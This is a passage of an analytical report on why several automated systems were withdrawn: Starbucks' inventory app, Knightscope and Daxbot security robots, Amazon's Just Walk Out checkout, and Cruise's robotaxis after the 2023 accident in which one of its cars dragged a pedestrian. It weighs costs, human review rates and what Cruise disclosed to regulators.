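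A scanning app for staff isn't necessarily a good substitute either. In 2026 Starbucks retired an app that counted milk, syrups and other supplies with a phone or tablet camera, nine months after announcing its deployment. The supplier, NomadGo, had advertised 99% accuracy, according to *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug* (Restaurant Technology News, 2026). In *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026), a shift supervisor said the app became less accurate over time and stores had to rearrange their storage for it. When the app overcounted a product, the store received too little of it. Starbucks said only that it was moving to a single method of counting, so these problems may not be why it retired the app.

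## Security robots in American cities, 2015–2026

Security robots patrol and film car parks, shopping centers and stations. The best known in the United States is the K5, made by the California company Knightscope. It is egg-shaped, weighs about 400 pounds and rolls at up to 3 miles per hour, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. It has four cameras and a button that connects people to a live representative. Customers lease it at an hourly rate below a guard's wage and hope a visible patrol will deter crime. Several later stopped using it, often without knowing whether it had deterred any crime.

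### Thirteen of 21 deployments ended

In August 2026 Proof News, a nonprofit news outlet, counted at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015 and found that at least 13 had ended. Its reporters searched news articles and contacted the contract holders, according to *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, which Proof News published with 404 Media. Knightscope had the most contracts and the most cancellations.

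Thirteen of 21 is 62%, but this is not a failure rate, because the count misses many robots. A search of news articles favors deployments that made the news, and every collection of public cases has a similar bias. An NBC News report, reposted in a forum thread called *autonomous security robots roaming the streets*, cites an earlier Knightscope annual report that listed 52 machines at 23 clients. Knightscope alone therefore had more clients at one time than the 21 deployments Proof News found over eleven years. The clients missing from the count may have kept their robots or returned them without publicity.

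The count also treats a one-month trial that led to nothing the same as a city sending its robot back early. Older deployments have had more time to end: ten years for a robot deployed in 2016, compared with one year for a robot deployed in 2025. However, the count may miss some endings because not every owner replied. A K5 rolled over a toddler's foot at a Silicon Valley shopping center in 2016, and another fell into a fountain in Washington, D.C., the following year. Neither property told Proof News whether its contract was still active.

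### Four contracts that ended

Dublin, a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, put a K5 called DubBot in a parking garage on 25 July 2025 and ended the program on 12 May 2026. In under ten months the robot identified no criminal incidents and contributed to no arrests or tickets. The city had paid $128,080 for one year of two robots and expected $60,532 back, for a net cost of $67,548, according to Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*. The second robot, intended for a park, never went into service. (404 Media says DubBot patrolled a park, but Vugrincic photographed it in the garage.)

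Dublin's spokeswoman said the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs", without saying which needs. The city had planned for two robots over two years at $238,440 and stopped well short of that, so this counts as a withdrawal rather than an expired pilot. Arrests and tickets are a poor test of a machine that can't make an arrest, but Knutsson reports in *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* that the city collected no other performance measures. The city has also added gate arms and mirrors to the garage, which may do part of the robot's job more cheaply, though it has not given that as a reason for the withdrawal.

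San Antonio International Airport tested a K5 for one month in 2024, then declined a one-year lease at $21,000. An airport spokesperson told Proof News that the robot struggled to scan badges, communicate and navigate, and didn't respond efficiently to a door alarm. Knutsson adds that the cameras had trouble focusing and the live video and audio feeds were unreliable. The price was probably not the obstacle, since it was about half the average American guard's annual pay of $40,000 and the robot could also work nights and weekends. Staff could see whether the robot had read a badge or gone to a door, so a month was long enough to learn that it often failed to do so.

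In September 2024, the trade site SecurityInfoWatch listed the San Antonio robot as the airport's first from Knightscope. Suppliers' lists of new deployments can evidently include short trials, so they are a weak guide to how many buyers have committed to the robots.

In Salem, Oregon, the city tried to keep trespassers out of a downtown garage with three robots made by the company Daxbot. They photographed vehicles that broke the parking rules, logged license plates and passed data to the police. The three-month pilot ended in April 2026, and a city spokesperson said there was no more money for robot security. Complaints about the garage have been "drastically down" since then, but a police sergeant could not tell whether the cause was traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols. Lack of money may fully explain why the pilot ended, although the city would have had a stronger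 case for finding more if it had been sure the robots caused the improvement.

In New York, the police put a K5 in the Times Square subway station in 2023. Mayor Eric Adams praised its price of $9 an hour as "below minimum wage". But an officer often walked beside the robot, partly to protect it from vandals, as Popular Science reports. Police officers earn about $38 an hour nationally, about twice as much as guards, so an escorted robot costs roughly $47 an hour, $9 more than the officer alone. In the cost condition, the intervention rate *r* was close to 100% whenever the robot had an escort, even if its software worked perfectly.

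The pilot expired in 2024, and city leaders did not answer when Proof News asked why they hadn't renewed it. A security officer at the station said he rarely saw the robot away from its charger, and it had been in storage since early December. Knightscope objected at the time to reports that the police had retired the robot for good, and the mayor's office said it was considering where to use it next. The robot's poor use of its working hours, the cost of its escort, or the city's loss of interest would each explain the decision.

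### Why buyers can't measure deterrence

A crime that a robot prevents leaves no record. The lack of recorded incidents at Dublin's garage could mean that DubBot scared offenders away, that nobody had planned to commit a crime there, or that crimes took place and the robot missed them. Victims' police reports could help identify missed crimes. To tell the other two explanations apart, the city would have needed to estimate how much crime the garage would have had without the robot.

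A small garage may not have enough crime to give a good estimate of a robot's effect. In an invented example, a garage normally has 12 thefts a year and a robot prevents a quarter of them, so the city would expect 7.5 thefts over ten months instead of 10. But if thefts happen independently and at a steady rate, even without a robot the garage would have seven or fewer in that time about 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the robot's effect, with a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, the city would need about seven years of data, even if it knew the normal theft rate exactly. That is longer than a Knightscope robot's expected life, which is three to four and a half years according to the NBC report.

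The test would be easier with a much larger effect or more sites. A robot that prevented three-quarters of the thefts would probably have a noticeable effect within ten months. Dublin had one robot in one garage, but a city with many similar garages could put robots in some and compare them with the rest.

Comparing crime before and after a robot arrives can also mislead, because owners tend to hire security when crime has been unusually high and would probably have fallen anyway. A Las Vegas apartment complex with a high crime rate had far fewer 911 calls after it leased a Knightscope robot, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Knightscope*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The manager said the robot had deterred crime and helped to solve vandalism reports, but a police official was unsure that it deserved the credit. The manager could at least check whether the robot had helped with the vandalism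 reports. Knutsson suggests that cities record similar evidence, such as how often people use the help button and whether the robot's video helps to solve a case.

For many of these buyers, the alternative to a robot was no patrol. In that case, *b* in the cost condition is the value of whatever the patrol prevents, which the buyer doesn't know. A useless robot and a modestly useful one look the same in the records, so a city short of money can feel equally justified in dropping either. This seems the best explanation for Dublin, where the city ended the contract despite no reported breakdown. It may also have contributed in Salem.

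Nobody can count the thefts that a robot or a human guard deters. But human guards also do work that a manager can see, such as calming an argument or opening a door for a visitor. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company near Columbus, told Proof News that de-escalation needs a human touch. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but a K5 robot can't step in to stop a fight.

### Withdrawals after public objections

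Some organizations withdrew robots they had reasons to keep. In 2017 the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, leased a K5 for about $6 an hour, when the city's minimum wage was $14. The shelter said vandalism and theft fell after the robot arrived, and its president said paying people to do the same work would be "cost prohibitive". After a widely shared report described the robot as a way to deter nearby homeless encampments, the shelter received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism against its building and stopped using the robot (Morris, 2017, *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*). Knightscope denied that the shelter had brought in the robot to clear homeless people from the area.

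People had also attacked the robot. In its first month someone covered it with a tarp, someone smeared it with barbecue sauce, and an attacker nearly toppled it, according to NZSA's *US Crime-fighting robot gets rolled out of town*. The city had told the shelter not to use the robot on sidewalks without approval, but the shelter could still have sought approval or kept the robot on its own property, so public rejection was probably the deciding cause. The shelter's claim about crime is weak evidence that the robot worked, since it covers a short period after a recent rise. It does show that the shelter gave up a robot it believed was working.

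The New York police had a similar experience in 2021 with Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that could climb stairs and open doors. Critics objected to the surveillance and to a display of force in poor communities, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called the robots "surveillance ground drones". The police cancelled the $94,000 lease in April, about four months early. *Bad dog! NYPD kennels its robotic K9 after backlash* (Morris, 2021) reports that a deputy commissioner complained the robot had become a "target" in arguments about race, while the mayor's spokesperson said the mayor was glad to see it go. The police were still evaluating what the robot could do, so they are unlikely to have cancelled the lease because of its performance.

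Two years later the police brought Spot back, this time for places too dangerous for officers or firefighters. A robot that enters an unsafe building is easier to defend because anyone can see the danger it spares a person. The city also had a new mayor who liked police technology, so the narrower job may not explain the return. Either way, public rejection of a robot can be temporary, and its owner may be able to reintroduce it for a different purpose.

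In both cities, the strongest objections came from people who were not customers of the robot's owner. A store loses a sale when a shopper who dislikes its robot goes elsewhere, but people who live on a patrol route have no purchase to withhold, so the owner may hear nothing until their complaints become a campaign.

### What the suppliers did next

Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, declined to discuss the ended programs with Proof News. Other clients have stayed. In May 2026 the company reported 20 new robots and renewals covering 21 more, including a ninth consecutive year with a large health system and an eighth with a Fortune 500 entertainment company, according to BriefGlance's *Knightscope Secures $2M in Contracts, Expanding Autonomous Security Footprint*. Novelty is unlikely to explain renewals over so many years. The renewals show that these clients value the service,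 but they don't establish that it reduces crime, because the clients face the same measurement problem as Dublin. They may be paying for video evidence, or to show visitors that they have done something about security.

Knightscope also says it has 434 clients in 42 states. That figure can't replace Proof News's 21 as a denominator, because the company also sells emergency phones and, since early 2026, the services of human guards. It bought Event Risk, a nationwide security guard firm, and now sells these services together with its robots and software. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $9.0 million, more than triple the figure a year earlier, but Knightscope (2026) attributes the growth to the guard business, so the increase is weak evidence about demand for robots.

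In the second quarter of 2025, before the purchase, Knightscope had revenue of $2.7 million and a gross loss of $0.9 million. It spent about $1.33 to deliver each dollar's worth of products and services, not counting research and most overheads. These figures include the emergency phones, but investors were apparently covering part of the cost of the robots, as Bossa Nova's investors may have done at Walmart.

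Proof News wrongly reported that Knightscope was "$273 million in debt". Knightscope's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists total debt of $4.6 million and total liabilities of $25.6 million. The company's accumulated deficit, its losses since it was founded, was $237.3 million. The reporters probably mistook this figure for debt and swapped two digits. A later filing wouldn't explain the number, since the second quarter's $14.1 million loss brings the deficit to only about $251 million.

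Nonetheless, according to the same filing, the company's auditor has substantial doubt about its ability to stay in business. It had $6.8 million in cash at the end of September, after a quarterly loss of $11.8 million, and on 2 December Knightscope (2026) announced plans to cut its cash costs by about $24 million a year. It is also preparing a new robot, the K7. Clients deciding whether to renew now have to consider whether the company will still be in business to maintain their robots.

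Daxbot has moved towards surveying sidewalks instead of providing security. Its robots disappeared from a mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona, in early 2026, after a video of a man outwitting one reached *America's Funniest Home Videos*. According to a regular visitor, the robots had stopped shouting at him to leave some time before they disappeared. Neither the campus nor Daxbot explained the removal. Since September 2025, at least nine cities have hired the company to survey sidewalks for compliance with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The robots produce a list of broken or obstructed sidewalks, and a city can send someone to check a sample of them.

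## Cashierless checkout in Amazon's grocery stores

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets shoppers take goods from the shelves and leave without stopping at a till. Its performance is easier to check than a security robot's, because a receipt is either right or wrong and video shows what the shopper took. But a person has to look at the video, and the main dispute about the system came to be over how often people did so.

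Amazon opened its first Just Walk Out shop, an 1,800-square-foot Amazon Go convenience store in Seattle, in 2018, and a grocery store almost six times as large in early 2020. Around that time Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, said there was "no such thing as size constraints", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Expands Sales of Its Cashierless Tech, While Scaling Back Itself* (2024). In April 2024 Amazon announced that it was removing the system from 28 Amazon Fresh supermarkets and two Whole Foods stores in the US (Del Rey, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, 2024). The withdrawal was partial, since Amazon kept the system in its Go shops and went on selling it to other retailers.

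### How the system produces a receipt

A shopper presents a form of payment at the entry gate, and the system links it to a numeric code that lasts for that visit, according to Amazon (2024). Ceiling cameras follow the shopper, and software detects when a hand touches a product.

The software then has to identify what the shopper took. Jon Jenkins, the Amazon vice president in charge of Just Walk Out, gave an example in Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Seeks to Boost Just Walk Out Accuracy with AI-Powered Model*. A digital map of the store lists 16-ounce cans of Red Bull at a certain spot. If the camera image shows a red and white can, and the shelf's weight sensor registers a loss of only 12 ounces, the shopper has probably picked up a Coke that somebody left in the wrong place. The system adds the Coke to a virtual cart, removes it if the shopper puts it back, and charges for whatever is in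 the cart when the shopper leaves.

Sometimes the evidence is unclear, for instance when two people reach for yogurt at once and the freezer door has fogged up. *Proactive resolution of event information* (Camp, Kumar et al., 2021), a patent that Amazon applied for in 2014, describes a procedure for such cases. The software gives separate confidence scores to the item, the action (taking or returning) and the shopper's identity. If any score is too low, an employee receives the images and sensor readings and decides what happened. If the employee can't tell, the system may send the shopper a question. Otherwise, the shopper need not know that an employee was involved.

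Companies don't always build what they patent, but Kumar confirmed the main step to Del Rey, saying that people check some low-confidence cases before the receipt goes out. The owner can choose the confidence level below which a case gets reviewed. Raising it means more reviews and fewer wrong receipts, so in the cost condition *r* rises and *e* falls. Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024) states that retailers and shoppers demand nearly 100% accuracy, which leaves little room to save money by tolerating mistakes.

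### The dispute over human review

The technology news site The Information reported that Just Walk Out relied on more than 1,000 remote workers, who labeled video for training and reviewed cases where the system failed. In mid-2022 there were about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, which summarizes the reporting. In Gizmodo's *Amazon Kills 'Just Walk Out' Development, Source Says*, a former senior member of the team said that people had reviewed almost all purchases at launch and were still reviewing between 20% and 50% of them in April 2024.

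Amazon called reports that the system relied on people watching remotely "erroneous". It said its associates label data to improve the software and don't watch live video to generate receipts. Jenkins said in Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out* that claims of heavy human intervention had "no factual basis". But Amazon told USA Today that associates used recorded clips to validate a small portion of shopping visits.

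These accounts conflict less than they seem. The figure of 700 in 1,000 dates from 2022, and Amazon says the share has fallen since. Jenkins was talking mainly about small shops with nearly identical layouts. Kumar told Del Rey that in the early days of the large stores his team had labeled "a significant portion" of transactions, though he thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high. He said the team did this labeling afterwards to train the software, not while it was producing receipts.

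The two sides mostly disagree about what the 700 reviews were for. If Amazon needed them to get receipts right, each new customer added work, and the company had largely replaced cashiers with remote staff. Dividing 1,000 reviewers among the 47 Fresh stores that had the system in the US and UK gives about 21 per store. That overstates the workload, since the same people also labeled training data and presumably served the Go shops, but the reviewing could still have used up much of the saving on cashiers. If the reviews were for training, they were a development cost that should have shrunk as the software improved.

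Even the costs of training a cashierless checkout system can recur in a supermarket. An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that new layouts and product ranges at Fresh would require significant retraining.

Neither side denies that people labeled shoppers' videos or that people settled some uncertain purchases. Amazon confirmed to Gizmodo that people settled some purchases and disputed only the percentage, which it has never published. *Amazon is removing its cashierless Just Walk Out system* (Day, 2024) reports that shoppers received their receipts a few minutes to hours after leaving. A queue of cases waiting for reviewers would explain the delay, but slow software might too.

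### What different review rates would cost

Suppose a cashier costs $1.00 per sale and Just Walk Out costs $0.60 per sale before any review. Suppose also that each review costs $0.80, unnoticed mistakes cost an average of $0.05 per sale, and no customers leave. These prices are invented.

| Share of sales reviewed | Review cost per sale | Total cost per sale | Cheaper than a cashier? |
|---|---|---|---|
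| 70% | $0.56 | $1.21 | No |
| 50% | $0.40 | $1.05 | No |
| 20% | $0.16 | $0.81 | Yes |
| 5% | $0.04 | $0.69 | Yes |

The system breaks even when people review about 44% of sales. The owner should remove it if the rate is 70% and install more if it is 5%. The former employee's range for 2024 includes the break-even rate, so even if it is accurate, we can't tell from it whether the system was paying for itself.

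The price of a review matters as much as the number of reviews. If each review cost $0.40, the system would cost less than a cashier even if 70% of sales needed review. Reviewers in India probably cost Amazon much less per hour than American cashiers, so a high review rate doesn't prove that the system lost money. The figure of 700 reviews per 1,000 sales may not mean that 70% of sales were reviewed, because a single large purchase can need several reviews.

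A larger share of visits to big stores would need review even if the software were equally good in every store. Ankur Sharma, who runs a rival company, told Gizmodo that customers pick up at most five or six products in a small convenience store but might pick up over 100 in a supermarket. If the software is unsure about 1% of items, each independently of the others, about 5% of five-item visits will need a review, compared with 26% of 30-item visits and 63% of 100-item visits. The same software could therefore meet Amazon's reported target in a convenience store and miss it by a wide margin in a supermarket.

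Cashiers also take longer with a full cart, which makes staffed checkout more expensive too. But taking payment takes about the same time for any purchase, so cashier time grows more slowly than the number of items, while the expected number of reviews grows in proportion to it.

### Why Amazon removed it from Fresh

According to Bloomberg, employees had known for more than a year that the system would not last in Amazon's biggest stores by the time headlines about reviewers in India spread in April 2024, so the headlines were not the reason for its withdrawal.

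Amazon says it replaced Just Walk Out because people doing a big weekly shop want to see prices and a running total. The replacement, the Dash Cart, is a shopping cart with a screen that shows the bill as it grows. Amazon reports that 98% of Dash Cart users were satisfied and that users spent 10% more than other Fresh shoppers. Neither figure shows that most shoppers preferred the carts, because people chose whether to use one, and those planning a big shop had more reason to. The carts accounted for 16% of Fresh sales, Jenkins told Forrester, although not every store had them yet.

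Still, the complaint about prices is believable. ABI Research's *Amazon Dumps "Just Walk Out"* notes that some customers were shocked when the emailed receipt arrived. Day adds that some disliked the entry gates, or felt Amazon had turned the grocery store into a high-tech vending machine.

Equipment was another problem. According to the former employee, Amazon wanted to cut the price of one type of shelf sensor to $100 but only got it down to $350. Existing stores sometimes needed extensive remodeling, and the cameras needed high ceilings. Kumar conceded that Dash Carts would always be cheaper, because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, while Just Walk Out's depends on the floor area it covers.

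Installation costs can't fully explain the removal, because Amazon had already paid for the equipment in these 30 stores. But it could still avoid the cost of adapting the system to a new store design. Tony Hoggett, the head of Amazon's grocery stores, planned to remodel most Fresh stores that year, according to The Information's *Amazon's Grocery Stores to Drop Just Walk Out Checkout Tech*, so it was a natural time to stop using the system.

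The explanations also overlap. To show a running total, Just Walk Out would have had to identify each item while the customer was still shopping. In 2014, Camp and colleagues had planned a display that confirmed each item soon after the shopper took it. A system that sends some receipts hours later can't keep a reliable running total, whether people or software cause the delay. So the uncertain cases that needed review may also be part of why shoppers had no running total.

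Dash Carts avoid most of this by having shoppers identify their own groceries. The first versions identified items with cameras, but newer ones have fewer cameras and ask shoppers to hold each item up to a scanner and enter loose produce on a touchscreen. Shoppers do work that a paid reviewer might have done, and they see the price immediately.

The cost of running Just Walk Out in large stores was probably the deciding reason Amazon withdrew it, though how much of that cost came from human review is unknown. Other retailers' decisions support this. Amazon began offering the system to large chains in 2020 but had yet to deploy it in any large store it didn't own, according to The Information's *How Amazon's Big Bet on 'Just Walk Out' Stumbled*, and those chains had no Dash Cart program to favor. The main doubt is whether Amazon would have kept a cheaper system, given that shoppers wanted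 to see a running total. Amazon has published no comparison of its stores with and without Just Walk Out that would settle this.

### Where the system fits

At the time of the removal, more than 130 shops run by other companies used Just Walk Out. Most were small and served people in a hurry, in places such as stadiums, airports and hospitals. Jenkins told Forrester that Amazon looks at profit per square foot. A stadium stand selling marked-up bottled water earns far more per square foot than a supermarket, so it can pay for the cameras.

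Stadiums also lose more sales to queues. Fans who see a long line at half-time may go back to their seats without buying anything, while a family that needs a week's groceries will usually wait. According to Amazon, which sells the system, the first Just Walk Out store at Lumen Field in Seattle had 85% more transactions and 112% more sales per game. The extra business makes *d* negative in the cost condition, so the system can be worth keeping even if it costs more than a cashier. This is a favorable case, and some of the sales may have come from other stands. But the stadium went from two of these stores to nine, which suggests that the people who saw the accounts were satisfied with the results.

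Even a small shop needs many customers to make cashierless checkout worthwhile. Bloomberg reports that some early engineers had worried that only heavy traffic could justify the cost of the sensors. Amazon put its Go shops in business districts, which emptied during the pandemic, and it closed eight of them in 2023.

### The technology and the stores since 2024

In July 2024 Amazon announced a new AI model for Just Walk Out. The old software tracked the shopper's movements, the items and the quantities one after another, so an obstructed camera could delay the whole sequence. The new model analyzes all the sensor data together. Amazon says it produces receipts faster and can handle rearranged shelves, which had been a difficulty at Fresh. Jenkins said the system had worked in stores of up to 40,000 square feet. Amazon did not reverse the removal, which suggests that technical ability was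 not the main obstacle.

Amazon says that by January 2026 the system was in more than 360 third-party locations in five countries and in the break rooms of more than 40 of its own warehouses. An executive at Amazon's cloud division said in SiliconANGLE's *More stores are ditching checkout lines* (2025) that customers were moving from pilots to orders for ten or more stores. Amazon also sells a version that reads radio tags on merchandise, which suits stadium clothing shops.

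On 27 January 2026, Amazon announced that it would close all 57 Fresh and 15 Go stores (Newser, *Amazon Gives Up on Its Go, Fresh Stores*, 2026), though Fortune (2026) counts 14 Go stores. Most were due to close by 1 February, but those in California would stay open longer to meet state requirements, according to VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon's store closures may signal for unattended retail*. Amazon said it had not found "the right economic model" for expanding the stores and planned to turn some into Whole Foods stores.

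The closures are weak evidence about whether the checkout technology worked. Amazon had started replacing Just Walk Out at Fresh almost two years earlier, and those stores closed even with Dash Carts. The Go shops used Just Walk Out until the end, and its cost may have contributed to their poor finances, but Amazon kept selling the same system to shops in better locations. Other companies now install it too. In September 2026, a member of Amazon's partner network, 365 Retail Markets (2026), announced a new checkout-free store at a technical college in Kirkland, Washington.

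## Cruise's robotaxis, 2023–2024

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It began charging for rides in June 2022 and was trying to expand there when, on 2 October 2023, one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise then took its driverless cars out of service everywhere, and in December 2024 GM gave up on robotaxis. Cruise's cars had remote helpers, much as Amazon's checkout had video reviewers, but the helpers had little to do with the cars' withdrawal.

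Much of the public evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but no regulators, so its account of the disputed meetings is based mainly on evidence from the company.

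### The accident

At about 9:29 p.m., a pedestrian crossed a downtown street against the signal. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the next one when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The Nissan carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, then threw her in front of the Cruise car, which was traveling at about 18 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

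The Cruise car may have been unable to avoid the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that she landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, the last moment when a braking command could have prevented contact. The car started braking only 0.25 seconds before the collision and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Braking earlier might have made the impact less severe, though Exponent did not calculate by how much. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since drivers typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect.

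The car's next action is much harder to excuse. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### Why pulling over caused harm

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on the estimated severity. The most cautious response was an emergency stop. After a less severe collision, the car pulled over to the outermost lane. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, because a car stopped in traffic can cause a second crash, but it was a terrible choice with a person under the car.

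The car pulled over because its software got the point of impact wrong. The software located impacts using the positions of objects it had been tracking just beforehand. The woman was lying on the road, and the relevant lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact.

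A mapping error made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabeled the edge of the lane, so the software did not treat the spot as an acceptable stopping place. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still even after the software wrongly diagnosed a side impact.

After a collision, the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible person, so better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough. The software also had to locate the pedestrian accurately. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault. At a meeting the next day, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly said it was good that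 the car had stopped after 20 feet, since its programming allowed it to drive up to 100 feet or one block to find a safe place to stop.

The part of the system meant to make accidents safer was brittle. Pulling over works after many ordinary collisions, but it offers little protection if the car bases that decision on the same sensor data that has just misled it.

Cruise's remote assistants were too slow to help. The car set off again 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman and reached its final stop seven seconds later. Cruise told California officials that the assistants gave their input only after that final stop. Notes from a company meeting the next morning attribute the "minor collision" rating to remote assistance, but Exponent, which examined the car's data, attributes the error to the software.

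Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its driverless cars in more than five million miles. With only one event, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about one injury per 200 million miles to one per 900,000. On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the cars until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". He may have been right about how rare it was, but the cost condition also includes *L*, the loss from each failure, and Cruise's loss from this one was enormous.

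### What Cruise told officials and reporters

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that proved them wrong, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees received this information before Cruise's first meetings with officials that day.

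Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, then wait for questions. The results varied widely.

| Audience | What Cruise first showed or told them | How the dragging came out |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator | A video on 3 October that kept freezing, and that Wood paused at the impact and did not resume | Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
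| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued the driverless permits | Disputed: most Cruise attendees remembered the full video, with glitches, while the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | Another government agency told the DMV |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video on 3 October, without technical problems | Officials noticed and asked about it |
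| California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services | A phone call on 3 October that did not mention it | Cruise supplied the full video on 19 October |
| Reporters | A clip that ended at the impact | *Forbes* published a local politician's account on 6 October |

The video worked in Cruise's meeting with the San Francisco agencies. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was, so the company probably didn't plan to hide the dragging from every authority. But it had no good reason to stay silent in the other meetings. In its preparation notes for NHTSA, Cruise called the movement the "biggest issue candidly", and staff in that meeting knew the video had cut out. According to second-hand accounts, someone at the DMV meeting felt that Cruise had "dodged a bullet" when officials didn't notice.

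Cruise treated the press worse. Its staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, hours after senior leaders had learned otherwise. Cruise's communications chief argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA are also hard to defend, because both left out the dragging even though the rules require a description of what happened after a crash. A paralegal prepared them, and nobody else appears to have reviewed the ten-day report. Cruise added the missing facts on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

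Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgment, and said the evidence did not establish that employees had intended to mislead regulators. But in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, and an innocent explanation is more plausible for the failed video calls than for the written reports.

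### The suspension and the halt

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately, and gave two reasons. It doubted that the cars could respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians, and it said Cruise's failure to disclose the maneuver had made their safety harder to judge.

The DMV could have objected to the car's behavior, its first ground for the suspension, even if Cruise had explained everything immediately. NHTSA received the full video within hours and still opened an investigation two weeks later, covering this accident and three other incidents with pedestrians. Quinn Emanuel's description of the suspension as a "self-inflicted wound" therefore puts too little weight on the car's behavior.

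Still, prompt disclosure might have led to a milder penalty. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had only asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. The October accident was more serious, so the department might have gone further even with prompt disclosure, but it would have had less reason to doubt what Cruise said about a repair. Lost trust was probably the deciding cause of the full suspension, although the cars' behavior alone gave the DMV grounds to act.

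The order applied only in California, and even there Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Cruise chose to stop its driverless cars in other states, telling NHTSA on 27 October that it was pausing them in all its markets to rebuild public trust and that no new incident had prompted the decision. It later extended the pause to supervised and manual driving. The loss of permission therefore directly explains the withdrawal in San Francisco, but only indirectly explains the withdrawals elsewhere.

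On 2 November Cruise filed a recall covering 950 of its automated driving systems to install a software update that, according to the company, would have kept the car stationary after the October collision. Cruise therefore had a repair for that fault within about a month, but it never reopened its driverless service to the public. The repair alone could not restore its permit, because the DMV also wanted Cruise to explain why it had not shared complete information and what it had changed.

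Vogt resigned on 19 November 2023. In December, Cruise cut 24% of its workforce, and nine people, including leaders of its legal and government affairs teams, left because of its response to the accident.

### Why GM did not bring the service back

Cruise resumed driving in some cities in 2024 with people behind the wheel. On 10 December, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development and put Cruise's technology into driver assistance for personal cars. It cited the considerable time and money needed to expand a robotaxi business, and increasing competition. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, added that running such a fleet was not the company's core business.

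The New York Times reported in November 2023 that GM had been spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise. Divided among the 950 recalled systems, that is about $619,000 per vehicle per quarter, or $6,800 a day, which is far more than any taxi earns. Most of the money must have gone into developing technology for a much larger future fleet, rather than into giving rides.

The cost condition covers only the cost of each ride, not this kind of spending. Even if a Cruise ride had become cheaper than one with a human driver, GM would still have had to decide whether future profits justified several more years of investment. The suspension made those profits more distant. Meanwhile, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, kept operating and expanding.

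The two stages of the withdrawal therefore had different causes. Before the accident, GM was funding Cruise and Cruise was seeking permission to expand, so the service would probably have continued for some time if Cruise had kept its permits. By December 2024, cost and competition were probably enough to end the service. Even if Cruise had regained permission in California, GM would still have faced large losses and a stronger rival. GM had a motive to emphasize cost over safety when explaining its decision, but the size of the losses makes its explanation believable.

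### How much human help Cruise needed

The New York Times also reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, who intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise gave much smaller figures, saying that remote staff assisted its cars 2–4% of the time and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Vogt added that cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and resolved many of these requests before a person looked.

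These figures measure different things and can all be true. A car averaging 10 mph in city traffic would travel 2.5 to 5 miles in 15 to 30 minutes. If remote staff assisted it for 2–4% of that time, each session would last 18 to 72 seconds. A car can therefore send several requests for help an hour and still drive without help at least 96% of the time.

The staffing ratio is also consistent with this. An assistant covering 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy 30% of the time, and one covering 20 cars at 4% is busy 80% of the time. The company would need some spare capacity because several cars may need help at once.

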